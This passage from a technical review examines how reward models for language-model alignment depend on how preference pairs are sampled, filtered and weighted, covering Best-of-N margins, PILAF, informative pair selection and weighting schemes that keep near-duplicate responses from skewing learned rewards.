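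The crowdworkers also shaped the distribution, because each conversation continued from the response they picked. Helpfulness conversations therefore drifted towards better behaviour, while red-teaming conversations drifted towards worse behaviour. The team believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others let workers move conversations in the better direction. At one stage, about 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data.

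### Ties, filters and pools of models

Anthropic's team kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference, and gave the rest equal weight. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators prefer response A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. If the ties are dropped, A wins 67% of the comparisons and the fitted reward gap is 0.69. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41. Dropping the ties also cuts the pair's weight in the loss from 100 labels to 60, so pairs of similar quality have less influence on the fit.

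Recent work still discards tied pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs from open and in-house sources. One source is HelpSteer3, an open dataset in which annotators score each pair from −3 to 3. NVIDIA discarded every pair scored 0, meaning a tie, which reduced the dataset from 40,000 to 36,000 pairs.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) starts with 117,492 raw pairs from HelpSteer3 and Skywork, another open preference collection. The team removed ties, invalid responses, duplicates and any overlap with test sets, which left 96,855 pairs, 18% fewer. They also removed repeated pairs with conflicting labels. This removes some errors but also the most direct evidence that people disagree, so someone with only the cleaned pairs can't tell a unanimous judgement from a contested one.

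In UltraFeedback, several models respond to each instruction and an automatic process scores the responses on several dimensions, as *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) explains. The choice of models largely determines the distribution of candidate responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also starts from a pool of models, and uses an active learning algorithm to choose which pairs to label.

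A wide pool brings in more kinds of response, but it can also confuse quality with authorship. If strong models write most of the winners and weak models most of the losers, a reward model can fit the data by recognising the strong models' style. Pukdee and colleagues' log-ratio result shows that, for independent generators, the learned score includes every difference between the winning and losing generators, whether or not annotators care about it. To avoid pairs that were too easy to tell apart, the NVIDIA team took good responses from a weaker model and bad ones from a stronger model for some of their data, for instance by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. This also offsets the usual link between a strong model's style and a high score, though a dataset that contained only such pairs would reward the weaker model's style.

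*ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for systems that call software tools, sets the distribution of comparisons more directly. It scores each response using rules, then picks pairs to balance small and large score differences, as well as the various data sources, as evenly as possible.

Even a public dataset usually leaves out part of this history. It contains the pairs that were kept, but if a response was chosen as the best of 16 samples, the other 15 are missing. It may also leave out ties. Ouyang and colleagues describe the mix of policies behind their comparisons only as "most" and "some". Companies that sell closed models generally don't publish their comparison data, so outsiders can't reconstruct either the candidate or the comparison distribution. Meta described its Llama 2 reward models but did not release them, so *UltraFeedback* (2023) could compare its own reward models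 only with the accuracies Meta reported.

### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Where the comparisons barely constrain a response's score, the score can depend largely on what the model learned from that text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such habits in ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family of open models. They asked 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked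 the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower, with differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based one preferred "Freedom".

The researchers also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. In runs on different amounts of data, the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. But that team had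 used a penalty that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and the penalty may have preserved the starting model's leanings too.

The same leanings appeared in the language models before any reward training. To measure them, Christian and colleagues treated the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, $\log(q/p)$, as a reward. The raw ratio gave extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities, $\tfrac12(p+q)$. With this weighting, "Freedom" was the most Llama-like answer, and "Love" was the most Gemma-like apart from a formatting mark. The researchers had to choose a base measure to get a sensible ranking, much as a developer does when choosing which responses to compare.

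One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so this method examines scores for responses that the comparisons do little to constrain. The biases inherited from the starting model may be weaker for ordinary responses. Still, the experiments show that two teams using identical comparisons can get different rewards if they start from different models, so a record of the data should also name the starting model.

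### A record for each reward model

A team could fill in the following record while the people who made each decision still remember it.

- Prompts: their source, any limit per user, and the share of each type of task.
- Generators: each model and version, with its share of the candidates.
- Sampling: temperature, length limit, and how many samples the team drew for each one it kept.
- Pairing: the rule for forming pairs, and the number of pairs per prompt.
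- Labels: who or what supplied them, how many per pair, and what happened to ties.
- Removals: the number of pairs before and after each filter.
- Fitting: the starting model, and whether each pair or each prompt has equal weight.
- Target: the policy or test set on which the team will use the reward model.

With these entries, someone else could estimate both the candidate distribution and the comparison distribution, and could compare them with the target.

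### What Best-of-N pairs teach

Many teams generate several candidates and label only a selected pair. In Best-of-N sampling, a team draws $N$ responses from the candidate distribution $\mu$ and picks the best one as the winner. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward such data define, assuming the selector always identifies the best candidate.

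The simplest case takes the losing response as a separate, independent draw from $\mu$. Let $F(y)$ be the quantile of response $y$, the share of the candidate distribution that is no better than $y$. All $N$ candidates are no better than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all are strictly worse with probability $(F(y)-\mu(y))^N$. The difference is the chance that $y$ is the winner:

$$P_N(y)=F(y)^N-\big(F(y)-\mu(y)\big)^N\;\approx\;N\,\mu(y)\,F(y)^{N-1}.$$

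The approximation holds when each individual response is rare, as is normal for long text. Because the winner and the loser are independent, the learned reward is the log ratio of their densities:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_N(y)}{\mu(y)}\;\approx\;\log N+(N-1)\log F(y).$$

This reward puts responses in the correct order. The margin between two responses is $(N-1)\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$, which depends on $N$ and on the other candidates. With $N=4$ and quantiles of 0.9 and 0.5, it is $3\ln 1.8=1.76$. If the team changes the generator so that the weaker response sits at quantile 0.2 and the stronger one stays at 0.9, the margin becomes $3\ln 4.5=4.51$, even though the two responses and people's opinions of them are the same.

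The gap arises even though the selector never errs, because the losing response is an independent draw and is sometimes the better of the two. When responses at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5 are paired in the data, the better one is the winner 85% of the time, compared with 99% for quantiles 0.9 and 0.2. The learned probabilities describe the sampling procedure, not how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

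| Quantiles of the two responses | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 8.82 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.50 | 4.51 | 22.56 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The bottom row matters for later policy training because an improving policy will produce mostly responses from the top of the original distribution, where the learned gaps are smallest. One remedy is to use the worst of another $N$ candidates as the loser. This adds $(N-1)\log\big((1-F(y'))/(1-F(y))\big)$ to the gap, raising it from 0.12 to 4.95 for quantiles of 0.99 and 0.95 with $N=4$.

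Teams usually take both responses from the same set of candidates, pairing the best with either a random other candidate or the worst. The winner is then always the better response, so the fitted margins stay finite only if the scores are limited. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with a fixed limit on scores, these margins approach those of the independent versions as $N$ grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ for best against random, and exponentially for best against worst. With four candidates, the formulas are therefore a guide to the direction of an effect but may be quite inaccurate about its size.

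### More candidates or more pairs

A larger $N$ widens the margins, so the fitted model can make bigger errors before it puts a pair in the wrong order. Pukdee and colleagues argue that it also weakens connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the responses together. As $N$ grows, the same few top responses win almost every time. If the loser is an independent draw, the comparisons form a star, with the best response at the centre and every other response linked to it. If the loser is the worst of $N$, almost every comparison is between the best and worst responses, and those in the middle are rarely compared.

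The star is less of a problem for connectivity than their account suggests. Let $\varphi$ be the difference between two reward functions that the data should tell apart. With an independent loser, the average squared disagreement over the pairs is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{P_N}(\varphi)+\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(\varphi)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_N}\varphi-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\varphi\big)^2\;\ge\;\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(\varphi).$$

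Two ordinary draws from $\mu$ give $2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\varphi)$. When individual responses are rare, connectivity therefore never falls below half of its value for ordinary pairs, whatever $N$ is. A more serious problem is that the outcomes become too predictable. If the top response beats both B and C 99.9% of the time, it takes a very large number of these comparisons to learn which of B and C is better. In the accuracy bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove, this problem appears in a constant that depends on the largest allowed score, which must grow with $N$. When the best response is compared with the worst, the $\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\varphi)$ term disappears and connectivity can collapse.

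Their synthetic experiment shows the expected trade-off. It used 16 items with a known reward and an independent loser, and the items were equally frequent in the candidate distribution and the test. With few training pairs, larger values of $N$ gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upwards, $N=2$ matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$.

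The reversal did not appear on UltraFeedback prompts. In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, an existing reward model labeled them, and the team fitted a linear scoring layer on a fixed language model. Larger values of $N$ helped when pairs were scarce and stopped mattering when they were plentiful. With 2,048 pairs, $N=16$ reached the same accuracy as $N=2$ did with 8,192 pairs. Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random candidate when there were few pairs, but the two did about equally well when there were many.

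Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a team should use a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller $N$ when labels are cheap. A knockout tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons to find the best of $N$ candidates. They state that it takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

| | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
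| Judgements, if each compares two responses | 30,720 | 8,192 |

If annotators judge two responses at a time, the larger $N$ takes more on both counts to reach the same accuracy. It saves labour only when choosing the best of 16 takes little more effort than choosing the better of two. This may be true of images, as Pukdee and colleagues suggest, but it is unlikely for long answers. A team that runs a tournament can also train on all 15 results instead of keeping one pair.

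### Changing the mix of candidates

A larger $N$ widens every margin, but changing the candidate distribution can widen selected ones. Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of two responses as the share of candidates between them in quality, $F(y)-F(y')$. It rose from 0.4 to 0.7 when the weaker response moved from quantile 0.5 to 0.2. They advise teams to put more candidates between the responses the reward model must distinguish, which means flawed but harmless answers for safety, since these lie between dangerous and acceptable ones, and nearly correct solutions for mathematics.

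They tested the idea on three datasets, with 512 training pairs each, $N=4$ and a random loser. They chose a band that covered 30% of the candidates for a prompt, centred on the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 85th percentile of the score. To raise the band's share of the candidates from 30% to 68%, they kept every candidate inside it and a fifth of those outside. To lower its share to 8%, they kept a fifth of the candidates inside and all of those outside. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

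| Dataset | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Enlarging the lowest band (centre 15) | Enlarging the highest band (85), by a substantial amount; shrinking the low-scoring region |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Shrinking the middle band (50) | Enlarging the highest band (85) |
| UltraFeedback (general) | Shrinking the middle-to-high region | Enlarging the bands at 30, 50 and 85 |

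On GSM8K, the generator was already strong. Its responses scored around 25, about the same as the test's correct answers, while the incorrect answers averaged around 15. Adding more top-scoring candidates therefore added few responses that scored between the two groups. The labelling reward model often scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones, so the team kept only test pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher. The test therefore excludes the cases where the labels would have misled the reward model trained on them.

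The safety result supports the practical advice better than it supports the explanation. For two responses at the 10th and 50th percentiles, enlarging the lowest band moves their quantiles to 0.23 and 0.77, so the between mass rises from 0.40 to 0.55. But the margin formula uses the ratio of the quantiles, which falls from 5 to 3.4, so the predicted margin with $N=4$ falls from 4.83 to 3.67. Enlarging the lowest band can't raise this ratio for any pair. A likelier reason for the improvement is that low-scoring responses appeared in more of the 512 comparisons, so the reward model had more chances to learn what makes them bad. A team can act on this without the formula by checking whether its data contain enough of the kinds of responses it most needs to tell apart.

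### Sampling for the policy's objective

Developers who go on to train a policy want accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only as a way to get a better policy. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the policy's objective, which is the average true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They ask which pairs would make a preference-fitting step improve that objective directly.

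Ordinary sampling falls short because of the shape of the logistic function $\sigma$. Let $\Delta$ be the current model's score gap for a pair and $\Delta^*$ the true gap. The logistic loss pushes on the pair with strength

$$\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)\;\approx\;\sigma'(\Delta)\,(\Delta^*-\Delta),$$

whereas the policy's objective calls for a push proportional to $\Delta^*-\Delta$. The factor $\sigma'(\Delta)$ is small when the predicted gap is large, so the loss neglects those pairs. Sampling each pair in proportion to

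$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)}=2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$$

cancels the factor. Relative to a pair with equal scores, a pair with a predicted gap of 2 should appear 2.4 times as often as ordinary sampling would produce it, and a pair with a gap of 4 about 14 times as often.

A developer can produce this mixture without listing any pairs. The constant 2 corresponds to two ordinary draws from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to one draw from a version of the policy that favours high-scoring responses and one from a version that favours low-scoring ones. The practical method, PILAF, chooses between these two kinds of pair with equal probability. It builds the tilted versions token by token, by moving the current policy further from the reference policy or back towards it. Each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary pair, but still needs only one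 comparison.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with Direct Preference Optimization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using prompts from HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they collected a complete new set of comparisons for a second round of training.

| How the pair arises | Reward | Distance from reference (KL) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
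| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's own implied score | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One draw from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. With new comparisons collected at every training step, PILAF again had the best objective, at −6.42, compared with −6.77 for pairing the best and worst of 8 responses and −7.11 for ordinary pairs.

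These results favour a milder selection than Best-of-N when the aim is a better policy. However, they come from a simulated labeller, a reward model whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry assumption. The statistical theory also assumes that the fitted class of reward functions contains the true reward. Neither the proofs nor the experiments cover annotators whose disagreements no single reward can reproduce, the case where the sampling rule would also change the learning target.

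### Choosing comparisons for information

Statisticians have long studied how to choose experiments that pin down a model with the fewest observations. Applied to reward models, the theory measures the information in a set of comparisons by the Fisher information matrix,

$$I=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that one response wins and $g$ is the difference between the two responses' features. A D-optimal design chooses the pairs that make the determinant of $I$ as large as possible, which makes the joint uncertainty about the parameters as small as possible. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the criterion to the features in the last layer of the reward model.

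The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split, 0.10 for a score gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. This is why *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties. It is also why uncertainty sampling, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a common rule of thumb, selects the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. Near-ties are most informative when noisy annotators follow a fixed reward and a team wants to estimate its gaps. Best-of-N sampling, which seems to do the opposite, addresses a different problem. It changes the gaps in the reward that the data define, making them wide enough to remain despite estimation error.

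A near-tie also needs a large $g$ to be useful. When two responses are almost identical, choosing between them is hard, and the choice gives almost no information about any feature. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that the best pairs are similar in quality but different in content.

Design criteria assume the model is correct, so they are less useful when it is misspecified. In the length example, where the model can fit only a slope, comparing lengths 2 and 4 gives the same difference in length and the same predicted probability as comparing lengths 6 and 8. The two comparisons contribute the same information under the model, so D-optimality doesn't favor either one, even though one leads to a slope of +1 and the other to a slope of −1. A team that suspects misspecification should first set the mix of responses to suit the intended use, then choose informative pairs within that mix.

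*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. It also describes designs that choose the annotator together with the pair. If annotators disagree, such a design determines whose preferences count most for which responses, so the choice of annotators should also be recorded.

### Comparing across prompts and sharing openings

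Developers can also compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, used each model to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and scored the picks with the reward model that had supplied the training labels. Across two datasets and six language models, training on comparisons across prompts led to higher-scoring picks than training on comparisons within a prompt.

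Comparing responses across prompts had the largest advantage when responses to the same prompt were alike. In one test, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these pairs often brought little improvement, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. When the researchers paired the best and worst responses instead, the advantage mostly vanished. Two randomly chosen responses to a prompt differed in score about as little as the two middle-ranked ones, so ordinary random pairing may waste many labels.

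Comparing responses only within each prompt leaves a separate constant undetermined in each prompt's rewards. Comparisons across prompts also fix these constants. A reward model can easily label such comparisons, because it can subtract any two scores. People may find it much harder to say whether a tax answer is better than a poem, and might favour the response to whichever prompt they like more. Sun and colleagues' results therefore don't establish that the method would work with human annotators.

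In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare responses to the same prompt, but let those responses share openings. They generate a complete response, cut it into segments, and generate alternative continuations from the cuts until the responses form a tree. They prove that, under their model of how reward models generalise, this can reduce uncertainty about the reward by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dataset. On three language tasks, policies trained with tree-structured data won an average of 65% of comparisons against the baselines.

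The tree changes the base measure as well as the uncertainty. With three segments and two options at each branch, there are eight responses and 28 pairs, of which 12 share at least the first segment. More of the labels are therefore spent on different continuations of the same opening. Each of the two sampled openings accounts for half of the candidates, even if the language model would rarely have produced one of them. A team that uses trees should therefore check how common its openings are under the target distribution.

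## Correcting for near-duplicate responses

Repeated sampling can produce overlapping responses, as trees do, because a language model asked the same question many times tends to give a few substantive answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings per answer depends as much on how a team sampled and filtered its candidates as on what people prefer. Responses that differ in wording but hardly in content are near-duplicates, or "approximate clones" in the literature. When annotators disagree, adding near-duplicates can change which response scores highest, as extra food descriptions did in the three-topic calculation. Several methods try to prevent this by making near-duplicates share weight.

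### Independence of clones

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for the same problem in elections. As Procaccia and colleagues explain, the candidates in a group are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a given outsider wins, or whether the winner comes from the group.

The Borda rule fails this test in the five-person vote on colours. Nobody ranked blue between red and green, so red and green are clones, even though everyone prefers red to green. Removing green changes the winner from red to blue.

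Reward models need a different version of the test. Annotators compare pairs and don't rank every response, and two sampled texts are seldom identical. Developers also care about all the scores, not just the winner. Procaccia and colleagues therefore measure similarity by the distance between the responses' embeddings. Let $r$ be the rewards learned from comparisons among a set of responses $\mathcal{M}$. Add a response $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in the set, and let $r'$ be the rewards learned from the larger set. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta>0$, some $\varepsilon>0$ is small enough to guarantee both

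$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } z\in\mathcal{M}.$$

The conditions require that the two near-duplicates get almost the same score and that the scores of the existing responses hardly change. The required $\varepsilon$ may depend on which responses are already in the set. The conditions apply only when the recorded win rates equal the true ones, because a new response that corrects sampling noise should change the scores.

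### Why the standard fit fails

The standard regularised fit adds a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$, to the logistic loss, and the learned scores still follow the Borda ranking. To show that this fit isn't robust, Procaccia and colleagues use noisy annotators with the same 40/30/30 split as in the three-topic calculation. Each annotator picks a response over the one ranked just below it with odds of 10 to 1, and the top response over the bottom one with odds of 100 to 1.

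| Response | Average win rate | Average win rate after copying C |
|---|---|---|
| A | **0.530** | 0.510 |
| B | 0.500 | **0.535** |
| C | 0.470 | 0.478 |

The copy of C in this example is exact, so its distance from the original is zero. A slightly different copy would have almost the same win rates and would also put B first, so making $\varepsilon$ smaller doesn't help. The fit weights every listed response equally, so adding a copy raises C's combined share of the weight from a third to a half, however close the copy is to the original.

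Developers can find and merge exact copies before fitting the reward model, but merging near-duplicates requires a similarity cut-off. Changing the aggregation rule may not be enough either. Halpern and colleagues note that maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over responses instead of a single winner, are unaffected by exact copies but can be affected by approximate ones.

### Weighting each response by its region

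The correction that Procaccia and colleagues propose keeps the logistic loss and changes how much each comparison counts.

1. Choose a reference space $\mathcal{S}$, a region of the embedding space that stands for all possible responses.
2. Weight each response $y$ by $w(y)$, the share of $\mathcal{S}$ that lies nearest to it, as on the line in the flight example, splitting ties evenly.
3. Multiply each pair's term in the loss by the product of its two weights, and each response's penalty by its own weight.

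The new loss is

$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

Suppose the reference space is a unit square and the data contain responses at three of its corners, including (1, 1). We then add a near-duplicate of that response at (0.9, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
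| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The top right corner's total weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420. If every response counted equally, it would rise from 0.333 to 0.500.

Setting the derivative of the new loss to zero gives

$$\sum_y w(y)\,P(x\succ y)=\lambda r(x)+\sum_y w(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

The left side is a Borda score with $w$ in place of the candidate distribution, and the learned rewards rank responses by this score. The correction therefore replaces the sampler's base measure with a uniform measure over the reference space. Procaccia and colleagues also show that the new loss amounts to fitting the whole reference space, where each point is assigned the comparisons of the nearest response.

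When all the weights are equal, the weighted and standard fits give the same rankings but different score sizes, although they have been described as identical. With $m$ responses of weight $1/m$, the loss terms shrink by a factor of $m^2$ and the penalty only by $m$, so the penalty becomes $m$ times as strong relative to the data. Dividing $\lambda$ by $m$ in the weighted fit makes the two comparable.

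### Why the guarantee holds

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit satisfies both conditions. A near-duplicate can affect the fit by shifting weights, adding a response to the set, and having slightly different win rates from the original. They bound each effect separately.

Adding a new point $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ moves the borders with other regions only slightly, so the weights of the other responses change by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The combined weight of $x$ and $x'$ also differs from the old weight of $x$ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

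If the copy had exactly the same win rates as $x$, the equation above would give both the same score, and their weights would act as one combined weight. Splitting a response into identical copies therefore doesn't change any scores.

For the real copy, the proof assumes that any annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple $K$ of the distance between the responses' embeddings. The copy's win rates then differ from the original's by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

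Together these changes alter the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The penalty gives the loss a curvature of at least $\lambda w_{\min}$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight, so the scores can move by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(\lambda w_{\min})}$. The copy must be four times as close to halve this bound.

With 1,000 responses, $w_{\min}$ is at most 0.001, and it can be far smaller when some responses are close together. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for sufficiently close copies, but the bound may not be informative at the distances found in a particular dataset. The correction also depends on the embedding reflecting what annotators care about. An embedding might place "take 5 mg" close to "take 50 mg" because most of the text is the same. The correction would then treat the two answers as near-duplicates and make them share weight, even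 though one is dangerous.

### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the correction on one request, "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators of three visitor types, with the same shares and topic rankings as in the three-topic calculation.

For each comparison in the original dataset, the team drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, allowing repeats, and asked the model for a description focused on each. The other dataset added restaurants as a fourth topic, which raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, so it contained about 2,000 descriptions, each appearing only once.

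The team embedded the descriptions with an OpenAI model and reduced the embeddings to 1,500 components. To estimate the weights, they drew 100,000 random points from the reference space and counted how many landed nearest to each description. They then trained small neural networks on each dataset, with and without the weights, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset and art had the highest in the dataset with restaurants. The Borda calculation predicts this change when food's share rises from a third to a half. Under the weighted fit, with the unit cube as the reference space, each topic's average score was about the same in both datasets. With a reference space of vectors whose coordinates were all within a factor of two of observed ones, romance again had the highest average score in both datasets.

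The experiment departs from the theorem in several ways. The theorem assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, whereas each dataset included comparisons for 1,000 of the nearly two million possible pairs. The team also computed the 1,500 components separately for each dataset, so the same cube covered different regions of the original embedding space. The scores stayed stable anyway, which is encouraging, but the theorem alone can't explain why.

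The prompts also required every description to fit a topic. Procaccia and colleagues doubt that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would divide so sharply, and they draw no conclusion about how common harmful near-duplicates are.

### What a uniform cube means in 1,500 dimensions

A random point in the square is often close to one of the responses, but in 1,500 dimensions it almost never is. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, and principal component analysis, which produces the components, shifts their average to zero, so a typical description lies no more than about 1 from the origin. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 on every axis, as the square does, a random point lies about $\sqrt{1500/3}\approx22.4$ from the origin, so all the descriptions are almost equally far from it. Descriptions also have many negative coordinates, so practically none lie inside the cube.

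Small differences then decide which description is nearest. A random point $s$ is nearer to $y$ than to $y'$ when

$$s\cdot(y-y')>\tfrac12\big(\lVert y\rVert^2-\lVert y'\rVert^2\big).$$

The random point $s$ is the centre of the cube plus a random deviation. The deviation's contribution to the left side varies from point to point, with a standard deviation of 0.29 times the distance between the two descriptions. The centre always contributes half the sum of the coordinates of $y-y'$. If the axis directions are arbitrary, this fixed part is typically 0.5 times the distance, so most of the volume would belong to descriptions with large coordinate sums.

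Those sums have no meaning because they depend on the direction of each axis, which the software sets by convention. Reversing an axis changes the sums but leaves every distance between descriptions the same. A cube centred on zero would avoid this problem.

Centring the cube doesn't make volume a good measure of content. In many dimensions, two wordings of the same answer can be nearly as far apart as two different answers. If all responses were equally far apart, a reference space that treated every direction alike would weight them equally, and the correction would do nothing. Drawing more random points wouldn't help, because 100,000 points already average 50 per description, and the precision of the estimated weights doesn't depend on the dimension.

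Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may contain many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers, so they also tried the space based on observed coordinates. Adding up the weights of all the food and restaurant descriptions would be a more direct check. By the three-topic calculation, romance should stay first if that total weight is below about 40% and the other two topics have equal shares. If the total were higher, something other than the intended mechanism would have to explain the stable ranking.

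In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues, including all three original authors, accept that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the reference space. They write that "the invariance holds relative to a fixed geometry", so a developer still has to specify when two responses count as close. In the flight example, doubling the length of the line halved the refund answer's weight.

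### Unequal weights for close neighbours

In the square, the correction kept the corner's total weight fairly stable but gave one near-duplicate 16 times the weight of the other. If the new response moves along the edge towards (1, 1), the original's weight falls towards zero, but if the two meet, ties split evenly and each gets 0.1875. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise nearest-region weights for such jumps.

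The theorem allows the jumps because near-duplicates have almost the same true win rates, so only their combined weight matters. But with one noisy label per response, the fit would depend mostly on the label of whichever wording got the larger region. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also warn that an attacker could place a near-duplicate so that it takes nearly all the original's weight.

They developed their alternative for combining tasks into a benchmark, but it applies to any set of points. Each response has a ball of radius $R$ around it. Every point inside at least one ball contributes one unit, divided equally among the responses within distance $R$. A response's weight is its share of the total. With a radius of 0.3, the three corners of the square start with a weight of one third each. After the near-duplicate is added, the distant corners get 0.311 each and the two near-duplicates get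 0.189 each. With a radius of 0.05, the balls don't overlap, so all four responses get 0.25, the same as without a correction.

Treating neighbours equally can conflict with preserving the weight of every small group of responses. Berriaud and Wattenhofer illustrate this with one isolated response and a cluster of three that gets half the total weight. If two of the cluster's members are much closer to each other than to the third, a rule that preserves the weight of every small group treats those two as copies of a single response. It gives them an eighth each and the third member a quarter. However tight the cluster is, the weights still differ by a factor of two, even when all three responses are almost identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer choose to treat neighbours alike, and let a new near-duplicate take weight from everything within a set distance.

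The ball method still needs a distance measure and a radius, and the radius is hard to choose in many dimensions. Two balls in the plane share half their area when their centres are 0.81 radii apart, but in 1,500 dimensions the centres must be within about 0.035 radii for the balls to share half their volume. A radius large enough to make two paraphrases share weight could therefore be nearly 30 times the distance between them.

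### Grouping responses by meaning

Another approach avoids volume by sorting the responses into groups with the same meaning and giving each group a weight. In the flight example, if the two recommendations get equal weight, each of the nine refund phrasings gets 1/18 and the rebooking answer gets 1/2. If each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights, comparing a refund with a rebooking counts nine times as much as comparing two refund phrasings. If a developer labels all 45 pairs once, the share of the total weight that goes to differences in wording falls from 80% to 31%.

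Semantic entropy, a measure of a language model's uncertainty, uses the same kind of grouping. Researchers sample several answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. They then add up the probabilities within each group and calculate the entropy of the totals. If the ten flight answers are equally likely, the entropy over strings is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The entropy over meanings is only 0.33, because the model recommends a refund 90% of the time.

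Semantic entropy groups the phrasings but still weights each group by how often the model produces them. Earlier work on surface form competition also treats "USA" and "U.S. of A." as forms of one answer, whose probability is the sum of theirs. Grouping therefore determines only which responses count as the same answer, and a developer must still decide whether a group's weight should depend on how often the model produces it.

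People can read the groups and challenge them, which is much harder with regions in a 1,500-dimensional space. Grouping also pools the labels of similar responses. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering for this reason, since most sampled responses appear in only one comparison. Near-duplicates may still remain among the clusters.

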